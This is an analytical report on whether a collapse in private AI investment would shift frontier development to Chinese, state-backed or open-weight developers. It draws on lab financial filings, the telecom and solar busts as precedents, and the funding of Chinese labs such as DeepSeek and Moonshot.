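# Would an AI investment bust shift frontier development to state-backed, Chinese and open-weight developers?

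## What would a private AI bust be, and why might it change who leads?

A few companies, most of them American, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The best known are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). Training one of these systems takes enormous numbers of specialized chips, and Anthropic and OpenAI have relied heavily on investors to pay for them. Since at least 2025, analysts have asked what would happen if investors stopped paying. A common answer is that the lead would pass to developers who rely less on Western capital, especially those in China. A related worry is that those developers might be less careful, so a crash would make AI more dangerous.

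The frontier means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building them. A private bust is a sharp, lasting fall in the private money available to Western AI developers, whether as equity (investors buying shares), debt or credit from cloud-computing companies. A bad month for technology stocks would not qualify. Neither would the collapse of a few firms while their rivals keep raising money, which has already happened. S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026) reports that three of the ten best-funded AI start-ups of early 2024 have since gone bankrupt, shrunk to a shell or lost their staff to a larger buyer, yet AI companies together raised more than $200 billion in 2025.

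Three groups of developers might gain from a bust. A state-backed developer is one that a government owns, partly owns or funds on terms the market would not offer. A Chinese developer is one based in China. An open-weight developer publishes its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone with the hardware can run and modify the models. One company can belong to all three groups. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that grew out of a private hedge fund, publishes its weights, and S&P Global counts it among the national champions that China subsidizes. Another Chinese lab might have both a state fund and private investors as shareholders. Governments outside China also back companies. In 2025, the US government paid $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel. The overlap matters because these properties protect a developer from a bust to very different degrees. Chinese government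 subsidies could continue after a US stock market crash, whereas publishing weights brings in no money by itself.

### How a frontier lab pays its bills

Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, and about 80% of that came from businesses that pay based on how much they use, according to its share prospectus (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Many of those customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. But Anthropic orders compute, the processing power that trains and runs its models, years ahead, and it owes much of the money whether or not anyone uses the capacity.

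Labs have covered most of the gap between what they earn and what they spend by selling equity. As the sums have grown, they have also begun to borrow against their chips. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, describes one such arrangement, reconstructed from other companies' filings. A separate vehicle bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. It carries about $35 billion of debt, of which the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. If demand for AI weakens, the chips lose value just when lenders most want collateral, and S&P Global warns that labs might then have to sell shares at distressed prices.

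Cloud companies supply the rest by investing in labs, which spend the money on the companies' services. Amazon, for instance, has pledged $8 billion to Anthropic, according to ORF Middle East, a think tank, and Anthropic buys compute from Amazon. These sources of money are not fully independent, because a cloud company that loses faith in AI demand may cut its investment and its credit together, and lenders will notice the cuts.

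Anthropic's accounts became public in the fall of 2026 because it was preparing to sell shares. On November 18 it priced them at $83 each, above the range of $70 to $78 it had first set. That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to both Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, and Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. The sale of 980 million shares raised $81 billion. Existing shareholders sold some of them, so Anthropic itself received about $79 billion before fees. A private placement brought the new capital to $107 billion, according to Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*.

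So no private bust had begun by early December 2026, but there was some strain. Borrowing had become more expensive, and Ortutay noted that several technology companies had recently dropped plans to go public.

The table compares the two labs' third quarters. Anthropic's figures come from its amended prospectus, filed on November 2 and covered in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from investor documents and unnamed people, as reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), the later *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026), and *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

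| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth on the second quarter | about 47% | almost 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.57 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
| Latest valuation | $1.5 trillion (share sale) | $1.25 trillion (private round) |

Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them, so the revenue gap is probably smaller than it looks. Many reports gave OpenAI's loss as $10.9 billion, but that figure leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Adding it back gives the $13.5 billion. Most of the $23.3 billion net loss that Anthropic reported for the quarter is an accounting charge that arose because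 its convertible notes (loans that turn into shares) had gone up in value.

A closed funding market would hurt OpenAI within months. The company expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, roughly 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). OpenAI is trying to raise $20 billion and had received about $11 billion of it by November. At the 2026 rate of $3.75 billion a month, the $11 billion covers about three months of spending and the full $20 billion a little over five. OpenAI presumably has cash left from earlier rounds, so it could last longer than that. The round has also gone slowly. *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has extended it. In February OpenAI told investors to expect a compute bill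 of about $600 billion, and by July the figure had risen to $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

Anthropic could hold out much longer. It has committed to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, but only $70 billion of that is due within twelve months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. The share sale brings the total to about $226 billion, more than three times the coming year's commitments. Ortutay's view that Anthropic would probably run through its cash quickly without new money therefore seems too pessimistic, at least for the first year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the opposite view, on the grounds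 that the company has spent very little of what it raised and had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

A bust would still affect Anthropic in other ways. It rents capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month under a contract that, according to capefearadvisors, either side can cancel on ninety days' notice. A lab that cannot finance long contracts has to rent at short notice, which costs more. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, which was much of the reason it made a loss. If customers cut back, its spending commitments would stay the same.

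A shortage of money would probably affect a lab's frontier work before it affected the products people use, because frontier work offers the largest saving. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion in the first half of the year on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models. Four-fifths of that spending therefore went on staying at the frontier. A lab short of cash could stop training, keep selling its existing models, and improve its finances almost at once, provided it could resell the computing capacity it no longer needed. It would lose customers later, as rivals' models improved.

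A bust would make Google's expansion slower and more expensive, but seems unlikely to stop it. Google designs its own chips, owns its cloud and can offer its models through search and phones. Its parent, Alphabet, had a market value of $4.54 trillion at the beginning of June, according to AP's *AI companies are barreling toward huge Wall Street debuts* (2026), and its older businesses earn enough to pay for model training. It does use outside money, and around the same time it announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). A bust would also hurt Google as a supplier, since Anthropic has promised to spend about $121.3 billion on its cloud.

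### The argument that China would gain

The best-known version of the case is *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance*, published in December 2025 by Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute. It argues that language models were reaching a plateau, with each improvement costing more, and that their makers had no clear route to profit. If investors lost faith, it says, American companies would shrink, raise prices and turn toward defense contracts. Chinese developers would be better insulated because they draw on a mixture of state investment, subsidies and private capital, and favor cheap open models over promises of a revolution. They would win the customers that Western firms had abandoned, especially in poorer countries.

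Set out in full, with the concern about safety attached, the argument has five steps, and each needs evidence of its own.

1. Private money for Western AI developers falls sharply and stays low. The 2026 accounts show that OpenAI needs such money now and that Anthropic could wait. The step also requires that nobody else, a government or a rich buyer for instance, makes up the difference.
2. Western labs retreat from the frontier. This takes evidence that they would cut training and not something else, and that Google would retreat along with them.
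3. Other developers carry on. Their money would have to come from somewhere the bust does not reach, which is less obvious since Chinese AI shares had a crash of their own in 2026. They would also have to advance without Western models to follow, when the best Chinese models still trail by some months.
4. Those developers take less care. Only a like-for-like comparison of safety practice (testing, safeguards, security, disclosure and rules for halting) can settle this.
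5. Catastrophic risk, the chance of very large harm from AI, goes up. Here the harm from less careful developers has to outweigh the benefit of slower progress overall.

Chatham House argues for only the first three steps, and its version of the second is milder than the one in the list. It warns of espionage, data harvesting, hidden backdoors and kill switches in Chinese systems that other countries depend on. Those are real concerns about sovereignty, but they have little to do with whether a developer tests a model properly before releasing it. Anyone who cites the essay as a warning about catastrophic risk needs other support for steps 4 and 5.

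It also started from the premise of a plateau, which did not come. By November 2026 Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it might "imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Rijo found the passage among the risk factors in the amended prospectus. Anthropic's quarterly revenue was twelve times that of a year earlier. The point about profit has held up better, at least for OpenAI.

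A bust could still happen without a plateau. Interest rates could rise further, or labs could undercut one another until even a popular product loses money. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. But the absence of a plateau matters for step 3, because followers can catch up cheaply only when the leader has stopped improving. While capabilities are still rising, followers have to pay for further advances themselves, and any Western lab that keeps its funding moves further ahead.

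"China would gain" can refer to a shift in share or a shift in leadership. A shift in share means that some group of developers does a larger part of frontier-level work, whoever is in front. A shift in leadership is a change in who builds the most capable system first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has ten frontier-level projects, seven Western and three Chinese, and a bust ends four of the Western ones. The Chinese share rises from 30% to 50% although no Chinese lab has done anything new, and the leader may well be the same company as before.

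Chatham House's scenario falls short even of this, because it describes a change only in who supplies the world's everyday AI. Western firms withdraw to expensive products and government contracts, which they could do while still building the best models, and Chinese firms win users with smaller, cheaper ones. Writing for ORF Middle East, Pranoy Jainendran makes the stronger claim that a collapse could let China replace the United States as the leading technological power. That claim requires Google to fail too, as Jainendran assumes, because if Google kept paying for training from its own profits, Chinese developers would still have an American company to beat after OpenAI and Anthropic had failed. But Jainendran does not explain where Chinese developers would find the computing power to overtake.

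## Did the telecom and solar busts move those industries to state-backed firms?

Chinese companies with state support now lead in telecom equipment and solar panels. Foreign firms once dominated both industries, and both went through a bust. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the telecom case as a cautionary tale for AI. But Chinese companies were gaining ground in both industries before the busts, so some of the shift would have happened anyway.

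### Telecom equipment after 2000

In 1999 the world's largest maker of telecom equipment was Lucent, an American company that AT&T had spun off along with Bell Labs. Lazonick and March, in *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies*, put its revenue that year at $38.3 billion and its workforce at 153,000. Canada's Nortel came second. Both sold heavily to phone companies that sprang up after a 1996 US law opened local telephone service to competition. More than 2,000 of them had raised $82 billion by the end of 1999 and they made up half of Lucent's business with phone carriers, according to American Affairs' *Who Lost Lucent?*. The manufacturers also lent customers money to buy equipment, much as cloud companies now invest in AI labs that rent their computers. By 2000 Lucent had lent $1.5 billion this way and Nortel $1.4 billion.

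Hundreds of the newcomers then went bankrupt. Lucent's revenue fell from $30 billion to $12 billion in two years, and in 2001 it lost $16.1 billion, more than all the profit it had ever made. Its revenue had fallen to $8.8 billion by 2006, when Alcatel of France absorbed it. Nortel lost about 90% of its market value between December 1999 and April 2002, but it did not file for bankruptcy protection until 2009.

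The first company to benefit was Ericsson, a private Swedish company. Its sales fell by 49% between 2001 and 2003, but it cut its research staff by only 34%. A Swedish bank and the Wallenberg family controlled most of the votes, and they accepted losses so the company would be ready when orders returned. Ericsson had also sold more to Europe's steadier phone companies. In 2010 it still led the market for carrier networks with 19.6%, against 15.7% for China's Huawei, according to Gartner estimates in China Daily (2011). Huawei therefore took about a decade after the crash to reach second place. By 2020 Huawei and its smaller Chinese rival ZTE together held 38% of the wider telecom equipment market, according to ITIF's *How China’s Mercantilist Policies Have Undermined Global Innovation* (2020).

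Much of the state support for Huawei and ZTE came before the crash. ITIF, a Washington think tank that favors a harder line on Chinese trade policy, describes how China made foreign manufacturers form joint ventures and share their technology. Imports fell from 100% of the Chinese market in 1982 to none of it in 2000, when Chinese-owned companies had 40% and the joint ventures had the rest. The government also paid for the first Chinese digital switch, finished in 1991, and the switch's developers advised Huawei and ZTE on building their own. Huawei's founder said in 2002 that without protection at home "Huawei would no longer exist".

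Credit for Huawei's foreign customers came later. In 2004 the state-owned China Development Bank agreed to a $10 billion facility, which it raised to $30 billion in 2009 (Light Reading, 2009). ZTE's facility grew from $8 billion in 2005 to $20 billion in 2012, according to the International Chamber of Commerce. The terms were generous. A Brazilian phone company that bought from Huawei paid about 4% interest, with two years' grace, when Brazilian firms typically paid 6% on dollar debt.

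Sources disagree on how much of this money customers borrowed. According to a letter quoted in China Daily, they had borrowed $10 billion by February 2011. In Taipei Times (2011), Huawei's William Plummer put the total since 2005 at $2.99 billion, against sales of more than $110 billion. Even the higher figure is about 9% of sales, though a loan could matter a lot in a market where Huawei was not yet established. Loans mattered most when other lenders had pulled back. The Mexican company América Móvil needed $1 billion in 2009, when even strong borrowers were paying very high rates, and its finance chief was pleased with the Chinese bank's offer.

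Lucent and Nortel had also financed their customers' purchases, but with their own money, so they bore the losses. State banks carried the risk on the Chinese loans, according to Fierce Network's *Huawei, ZTE leading vendor finance wars*. Sweden and the United States also had export lenders, but their loans were generally much smaller. A bust therefore gives state-backed suppliers an advantage, because subsidized credit is worth more when private credit is scarce.

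It is harder to show that Huawei caused its rivals' collapse. ITIF blames Chinese competition for Nortel's bankruptcy and, less firmly, for Lucent's decline. *Who Lost Lucent?* does too, but its author, Robert Atkinson, was ITIF's president, so the two sources are not independent. Most of Lucent's collapse came in 2001 and 2002, before the Chinese bank had opened its credit line. The University of Ottawa's *Key lessons learned from the demise of Nortel* (2014), which draws on interviews with most of Nortel's major customers and nearly half its officers, found problems that began before 1997. It lists a misread market, poor financial management and customers who no longer believed Nortel would be around to support its products. On this evidence, the bust and bad management ruined the two companies, and the Chinese state ensured that Huawei was among the firms able to replace them. Without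 the crash, Huawei would probably still have become a major supplier, but more slowly.

It is less clear whether technical leadership also moved. ITIF argues that Ericsson and Nokia remained more innovative even after losing customers, based on each company's patents divided by its market share. But a company that gains market share scores lower on this measure even if it invents just as much. Some studies that simply count 5G patents put Huawei well ahead.

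### Solar panels from 2008 to 2013

China entered the solar industry in 2001 and within six years made more solar cells than any other country, with almost no customers at home, according to *Climate Technology and Development Case* (Gallagher, 2018). Chinese manufacturers' share of world solar cell output, counting those in Taiwan, rose from 20% in 2006 to 44% in 2008, according to Fabricating & Metalworking's *China’s Output of Solar Cells Jumps to 44 Percent of World Total*. By 2011 China shipped 63% of the world's finished panels.

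Panel prices, meanwhile, had collapsed from more than $3.50 per watt in 2007 to about $1.15 in the summer of 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Market Dynamics That May Have Contributed to Solyndra’s Bankruptcy* (2011). Polysilicon, the main raw material, had become far cheaper, and manufacturers had added capacity faster than customers could use it. Chinese companies added much of this capacity, and Ball (2013), in *China’s Solar-Panel Boom and Bust*, attributes a price drop of some 40% in 2011 alone to their expansion. European governments then cut solar subsidies, partly because panels had become so cheap, and the cuts hurt demand further. The shift to Chinese manufacturers therefore helped cause the solar bust, whereas the argument about AI is that a bust would cause the shift.

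Solyndra, a Californian company, was badly placed to survive this because its main advantage was that its panels needed no polysilicon. That was attractive in 2008, when polysilicon cost up to $460 a kilogram, but much less so at $50. According to one analysis of its accounts, Solyndra sold panels for $3.24 per watt that cost more than $6 per watt to make. It had raised $1 billion from private investors and received a $535 million loan guarantee from the US government, so in a narrow sense it was state-backed too. It filed for bankruptcy in September 2011, and Q-Cells, a leading German manufacturer, filed for insolvency in April 2012.

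Chinese companies also failed. Suntech, once the world's largest solar panel maker, had received tens of millions of dollars from the city of Wuxi. Recharge relayed a report that local banks had lent it another 200 million yuan (about $32 million) to keep it going. But in March 2013 eight Chinese banks pushed its main subsidiary into bankruptcy. Analysts at IHS, quoted in AltEnergyMag's *The Rise and Fall of Suntech* (2013), blamed poor investments, bad pricing and American import duties, and thought the banks might be losing patience with weak manufacturers. China's banking regulator warned lenders that the industry was a credit risk, according to PV Tech's *Solar shakeout*.

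Local governments were more forgiving. The debts of LDK, a panel and wafer maker, grew from $617 million in 2007 to $6 billion in 2011, and its home city used public money to help repay them. LDK was the city's largest taxpayer, which helps explain the rescue. In ChinaFile's *Shedding Light on the Solar Crisis*, the economist Liu Shengjun argued that such rescues prolonged the glut by keeping hopeless companies open at the expense of healthy ones.

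Even so, the number of Chinese panel makers fell from about 650 to between 300 and 400, according to REN21's *Renewables 2014 Global Status Report* (2014). China's share of production held up, at almost two-thirds in 2012 and 67% in 2013, when Europe had 9% and the United States 2.6%, REN21 found. So most of the shift had happened before the worst of the shakeout. Government support revived Chinese demand by the end of 2013, according to IEA's *Special Report on Solar PV Global Supply Chains* (2022), and by 2021 China had more than 80% of every stage of manufacturing.

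Western panel makers would have struggled even without a glut because their costs were higher. Goodrich, Powell and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the drivers of regional trends in solar photovoltaic manufacturing*, modeled typical factories in the United States and China and calculated the lowest price at which each could earn an adequate return. For early 2012, that price was $1.19 per watt in the United States and $0.91 in China, a gap of 23%. China's higher inflation and the higher returns its investors demanded canceled out its savings on labor. Direct subsidies explained 18% of the gap, and larger factories and cheaper local suppliers explained the other 82%.

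But the 18% understates the state's role. Chinese manufacturers could borrow at a real interest rate of about minus 0.1%, compared with 1.7% for American manufacturers, and they used such loans to build factories four times as large as American ones. Goodrich and colleagues count the interest saved as a subsidy, but they attribute the savings from larger factories to scale. They acknowledge that access to capital had a large indirect effect.

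A bust contributed more to China's rise in polysilicon than in other parts of the solar industry. In 2010 the United States, Germany, South Korea, Japan and China each had between 15% and 30% of the polysilicon market. China then expanded twice as fast as everyone else, prices fell by 70%, and many foreign producers gave up. By 2021 China made about 80% of the polysilicon used in solar panels. Chinese duties on American and Korean polysilicon also contributed to the shift.

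### Internet services after the dot-com crash

The crash that ruined Lucent also destroyed many American internet companies, but the United States kept its lead in internet services. Amazon survived a fall of more than 90% in its share price. Google grew through the downturn and went public in 2004. Chinese internet companies became very large at home but did not displace American ones in most other countries.

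Lucent's customers were a few hundred phone companies that made large purchases, so a state bank could win them over with a low-interest loan. Search engines and online shops had millions of users who paid little or nothing, so cheap credit would not have persuaded them to switch. A rival also could not have bought these companies' accumulated software, data and user base from an equipment supplier.

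Cisco, an American maker of internet hardware with large cash reserves, also survived the crash, so the contrast is not simply between hardware and services. According to ITIF, Cisco has almost half the market outside China for core routers (the machines that direct traffic at the center of a network), while Huawei has less than 20%. Huawei sells more worldwide only because Cisco has so little of the Chinese market.

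### How frontier AI compares

Five conditions might explain why one industry moved and another stayed. The entries below are rough judgments.

| Condition | Telecom equipment | Solar panels | Internet services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardized product | Partly | Yes | No |
| Equipment and know-how that transfer easily | Yes, through joint ventures | Yes, from suppliers selling worldwide | Only in part |
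| Patient state credit for challengers | Yes, mainly for customers | Yes, mainly for manufacturers | Little outside China |
| Demand that outlasts the bust | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cash-rich survivors in the West | A few | Very few | Several |

Demand recovered in all three industries, so firms still had a market to compete for, but the recovery cannot explain why the industries turned out differently.

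Everyday AI is becoming a fairly standard product. Business customers can switch easily, and a cheaper model is often good enough. At the frontier, the product keeps changing. A solar company could take the market by making last year's panel at a lower price, but a lab that sells last year's model is no longer at the frontier. In this respect, the solar case is evidence that a bust could shift market share, but little evidence that it would change who leads frontier development.

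Equipment is a bigger obstacle for Chinese AI developers than it was for Chinese solar companies. Goodrich and colleagues found that solar factories in China and the United States could buy the same machines from the same vendors, but US export controls restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Know-how spreads more easily, through published research and people changing jobs, but it does not replace the chips.

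State credit would also have to be much larger than it was in telecom or solar. ITIF cites a Wall Street Journal estimate that Huawei had access to as much as $75 billion in state support over 25 years, or $3 billion a year. OpenAI alone expects to burn 15 times that annual amount in 2026. All of China's investment in new solar manufacturing from 2011 to 2022 came to a little over $50 billion, according to the IEA. Chinese labs spend far less than OpenAI and would not need to match its spending to stay close behind, but they might need to in order to overtake it. If provinces each backed a local AI champion, as they did in solar, they would also spread scarce chips across many projects, while a frontier training run needs them in one place.

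If demand for AI holds up, it would help the incumbent developers more than demand helped solar firms. Solyndra lost money on every panel, so selling more could not save it. Anthropic earns far more from customers than it spends serving them, so it could survive for a while by cutting research. But it might not recover from those cuts. Lucent made deep cuts to satisfy investors and never regained its position when the market recovered.

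The West also has a cash-rich survivor in Google. Ericsson's example suggests that patience matters as well as cash, and Google is well placed to be patient because its founders, like Ericsson's main owners, hold shares with extra votes. Google might still decide that frontier training was no longer worth the money. If it didn't, a bust that eliminated OpenAI and Anthropic would leave Google in much the position Ericsson held in 2003, with Chinese rivals behind it but gaining customers. Huawei took until 2010 to become second in its market, and ChatGPT is only four years old.

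## Would Chinese developers keep their funding?

The companies that build China's best AI models have relied less on the state than Huawei and the solar manufacturers did. Most of their money comes from founders, large Chinese technology companies and stock-market investors, and a Western bust could affect all of these to some degree.

### Who pays for the labs

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, like Google, pay for AI out of older businesses. Alibaba earns its money mainly from online shopping and cloud computing, Tencent from games, advertising and payments, and ByteDance from advertising on video apps such as TikTok. A bust would hurt their share prices, but they would not need new investors to train their next models. Buyers of existing shares valued ByteDance, which is still private, at around $600 billion in the spring of 2026, according to Caixin Global's *China's Tech Sector Catches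 AI Funding Fever* (2026).

The other leading developers are start-ups. WireScreen's ownership study *Built and Owned* (2026) covers five of them: DeepSeek, Moonshot (maker of the Kimi models), Zhipu (also called Z.ai), MiniMax and StepFun. Tencent has invested in all five and Alibaba in three, although both offer competing models.

| Start-up | Main sources of money | Government stake, August 2026 | Stock market |
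|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Its founder, Tencent, the battery maker CATL | 0.28% | Plans to list in Shanghai |
| Moonshot | Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan, venture funds | 18.1% | Plans to list in Hong Kong |
| Zhipu | Public shareholders, and earlier Tencent, Ant and Meituan | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University | Hong Kong since January 2026 |
| MiniMax | Public shareholders, Alibaba | No figure | Hong Kong since January 2026 |

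Government bodies indirectly hold 18.1% of Moonshot's Beijing company, according to WireScreen. None of the company's thirteen direct shareholders is a government body, but some are investment funds, and WireScreen traced those funds back to their own investors and found 18 government bodies. The national pension fund has the largest stake, at 7.4%, followed by Shenzhen's finance bureau with 2.7%. These figures cover only the Beijing company, so the state's share of the whole group could be different. A pension fund that invests through a venture fund has little say over how Moonshot trains its models, but Western investors cannot withdraw its money.

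State investors later invested in Moonshot more openly. In May 2026 its new shareholders included a Beijing city AI fund, a fund under a Shanghai state group and the state-owned phone company China Mobile, according to *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026). But the venture arm of Meituan, a food delivery company, led the funding round.

None of these start-ups could cover its costs from revenue yet. In 2025 MiniMax had revenue of $79 million and Zhipu had 724 million yuan (about $108 million), but both made losses.

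### What DeepSeek agreed to in 2026

DeepSeek took no outside money for its first three years, when founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund covered all its costs. Liang changed his mind about outside funding in the spring of 2026, when bigger companies were hiring his researchers. The technical report on DeepSeek's V4 model lists nearly 300 authors, ten of whom had already left. Huxiu's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026) reports that employees' share options had no market price and that a funding round would give them one. DeepSeek was also starting to build its own data centers.

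In May it looked as if the Big Fund, the state fund that finances China's chip industry, would lead DeepSeek's funding round. The Next Web's *China’s Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round* described DeepSeek as becoming a state-backed national champion. *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) went further and said the money had come from the Chinese government.

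The round closed in June on very different terms, raising about 51 billion yuan ($7.5 billion). Liang paid 20 billion of this, Tencent 10 billion and CATL 5 billion. The only state fund among the named investors was the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which paid about 980 million yuan, or 2% of the total. The Big Fund took part indirectly, since its third phase had supplied 60 billion of the AI fund's 60.06 billion yuan, according to Zhang (2025).

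The AI fund did get better terms than anyone else. Other outside investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, which gave them no votes, and they agreed not to sell for five years. The AI fund bought its shares directly, can vote them and can sell at any time, according to 陈 (2026), *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Its 0.28% stake is too small to outvote Liang, but the Chinese government can influence a Chinese company without a shareholder vote.

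A second round, which closed on October 22, raised about 105.5 billion yuan ($15.7 billion) and valued DeepSeek at 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). Tencent and CATL again paid the most, about 9.6% of the round each. China Mobile and an entity under Citic Securities, a state-linked broker, each paid about 7.7%, or roughly 8 billion yuan, which is eight times what the AI fund paid in June. 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, also names China Telecom and the investment bank CICC among the state-linked investors, and notes that the new investors again got no votes. WireScreen put Liang's economic stake at 81.6% before this round, so it should still be about two-thirds.

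The two rounds brought in about $23 billion. At its 2026 rate, OpenAI would burn that much cash in six months, but DeepSeek has spent far less, with a net loss of only 715 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026. Its costs will now rise steeply because it plans a data center in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. At the September price of about 250,000 yuan each, the chips would cost 40 billion yuan, about a quarter of what DeepSeek has raised. Huawei could offer only about 16,000 at first, so for now chip supply limits DeepSeek more than money does.

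### How a Western bust could reach China

Investors price Chinese labs by comparing them with American ones, and they have been paying more for each dollar of Chinese revenue. In May, Anthropic was valued at 20 to 30 times its annual recurring revenue (recent revenue converted to a yearly rate), while MiniMax and Zhipu traded at more than 100 times theirs, according to Caixin Global. Investors in DeepSeek's second round valued it at $92 billion, about 90 times its revenue, which was running at about $1 billion a year in September. Investors in Anthropic's November share sale paid about 22 times revenue. At that multiple, DeepSeek would be worth about $22 billion, and a Western bust would push the multiple lower.

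A lab whose valuation falls keeps the money it has already raised, but its next round becomes harder and its employees' options lose value. That could be a serious problem for DeepSeek, which raised money partly to put a high price on its options. It created a new option pool worth about 17.5 billion yuan at the first round's price. If the pool lost most of its value, Tencent and ByteDance, which have both hired some of DeepSeek's best-known researchers, could again use cash to hire more.

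A stock market closed to new listings would be worse for Moonshot than for DeepSeek. Moonshot hopes to list in early 2027, according to Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026). Osawa's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* reports that the company has filed its application, after dismantling an overseas holding company because of new Chinese rules. DeepSeek also hopes to list in 2027, but it already has its money, and most of the investors who bought in June cannot sell until 2031. If DeepSeek files this year, Chinese rules will keep the October investors from selling before 2029.

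Venture funds generally need stock market listings to get their money out. Caixin Global credits the reopening of listings in 2025 with reviving Chinese venture capital, but even after that, fund managers were looking for about 2.5 times as much money as investors had to offer. If listings stopped again, new funds would find it harder to raise money and would have less to invest in the labs.

The big technology companies could also cut back. Tencent has invested in all five start-ups, so a change in its plans would affect them all. It earns most of its money from people and businesses in China, so a Western AI bust would probably hurt its profits only if it caused a wider slump. CATL has more to lose. The Information reported in May that CATL was trying hard to sell power equipment to AI data centers, and a bust would shrink that market. Some of DeepSeek's other investors look less committed.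 During the second round, several of the venture firms involved were raising new funds from listed companies, including a maker of furniture fabrics that put in 50 million yuan and might not invest again if its own shares fell.

Foreign investors matter less, because the American and Chinese governments have both restricted them. The United States barred its investors from backing Chinese AI and chip companies from January 2025. In April 2026 China's planning agency told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American money without permission, Lazarus reports. DeepSeek was not looking for foreign investors anyway. American investors therefore have little left to withdraw from the private start-ups, although foreign funds can still trade shares in Hong Kong.

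Exports are a bigger weakness. Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink make optical parts for data centers, many of them American. A bust would cut their orders, and Washington is already moving to ban them from US data centers. Memory chips connect exports to the labs more directly. CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, had first-quarter revenue of 50.8 billion yuan, up 719% on a year earlier, because of AI demand. Its founder also chairs another chipmaker, GigaDevice, whose venture arm planned to put about 5 billion yuan into DeepSeek's second round. If a bust brought memory prices down, the chipmakers would have less money to invest. But labs would also pay less for hardware. Huawei had raised the price of its AI chips by 20% to 50% in two months because memory was scarce.

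### What happened when Chinese shares crashed

Chinese AI stocks crashed in 2026 without a Western bust to cause it. According to a Reuters analysis published in The Straits Times in late October, *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026), the STAR50, a mainland index of AI and chip companies, fell 40% in less than four months and lost about $480 billion in value. The Nasdaq had fallen only 6% from its record high. Before the crash, the STAR50 traded at nearly 250 times its companies' yearly earnings. Afterward it still traded at around 100 times, compared with 30 for the Nasdaq 100. Traders blamed high prices, tax bills and the threat of foreign bans on Chinese equipment, among other things.

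Zhipu's shares fell 89%, from a peak of HK$2,980 on June 22, according to Huxiu, to HK$329.4 on November 24, according to TMTPost's *港股大模型股高开低走，智谱震幅近20%*. Eastmoney's *港股大模型股震荡走低 智谱跌超11%* (2026) reported a further fall of more than 11% the next day. Worries about AI were only part of the reason. In July, early shareholders in Zhipu and MiniMax became free to sell, the start of a wave of lock-up expiries that would free $11.5 billion of shares for sale, according to Chan's *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end* (2026). The shares had also been volatile before the crash. Caixin's *解禁期临近 智谱、MiniMax两周时间股价接近腰斩* (2026) reported on June 12 that both had lost almost half their value in two weeks, and Zhipu reached its peak ten days later.

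The labs still raised money. DeepSeek was seeking at least 10 billion yuan when talks on its second round began in July. It paused the talks, restarted them in August at a valuation of about 500 billion yuan before the new investment, and finished in October with ten times the original target at the same valuation. Moonshot closed a round at a valuation of $30 billion in July, according to *China’s Moonshot AI accelerates fundraising push ahead of planned IPO* (Jiang, 2026), and its valuation had reached $50 billion by early October. *MiniMax bets US$2 billion on AI infrastructure* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that MiniMax raised HK$16 billion ($2 billion) in July from new shares and convertible bonds while its share price was falling.

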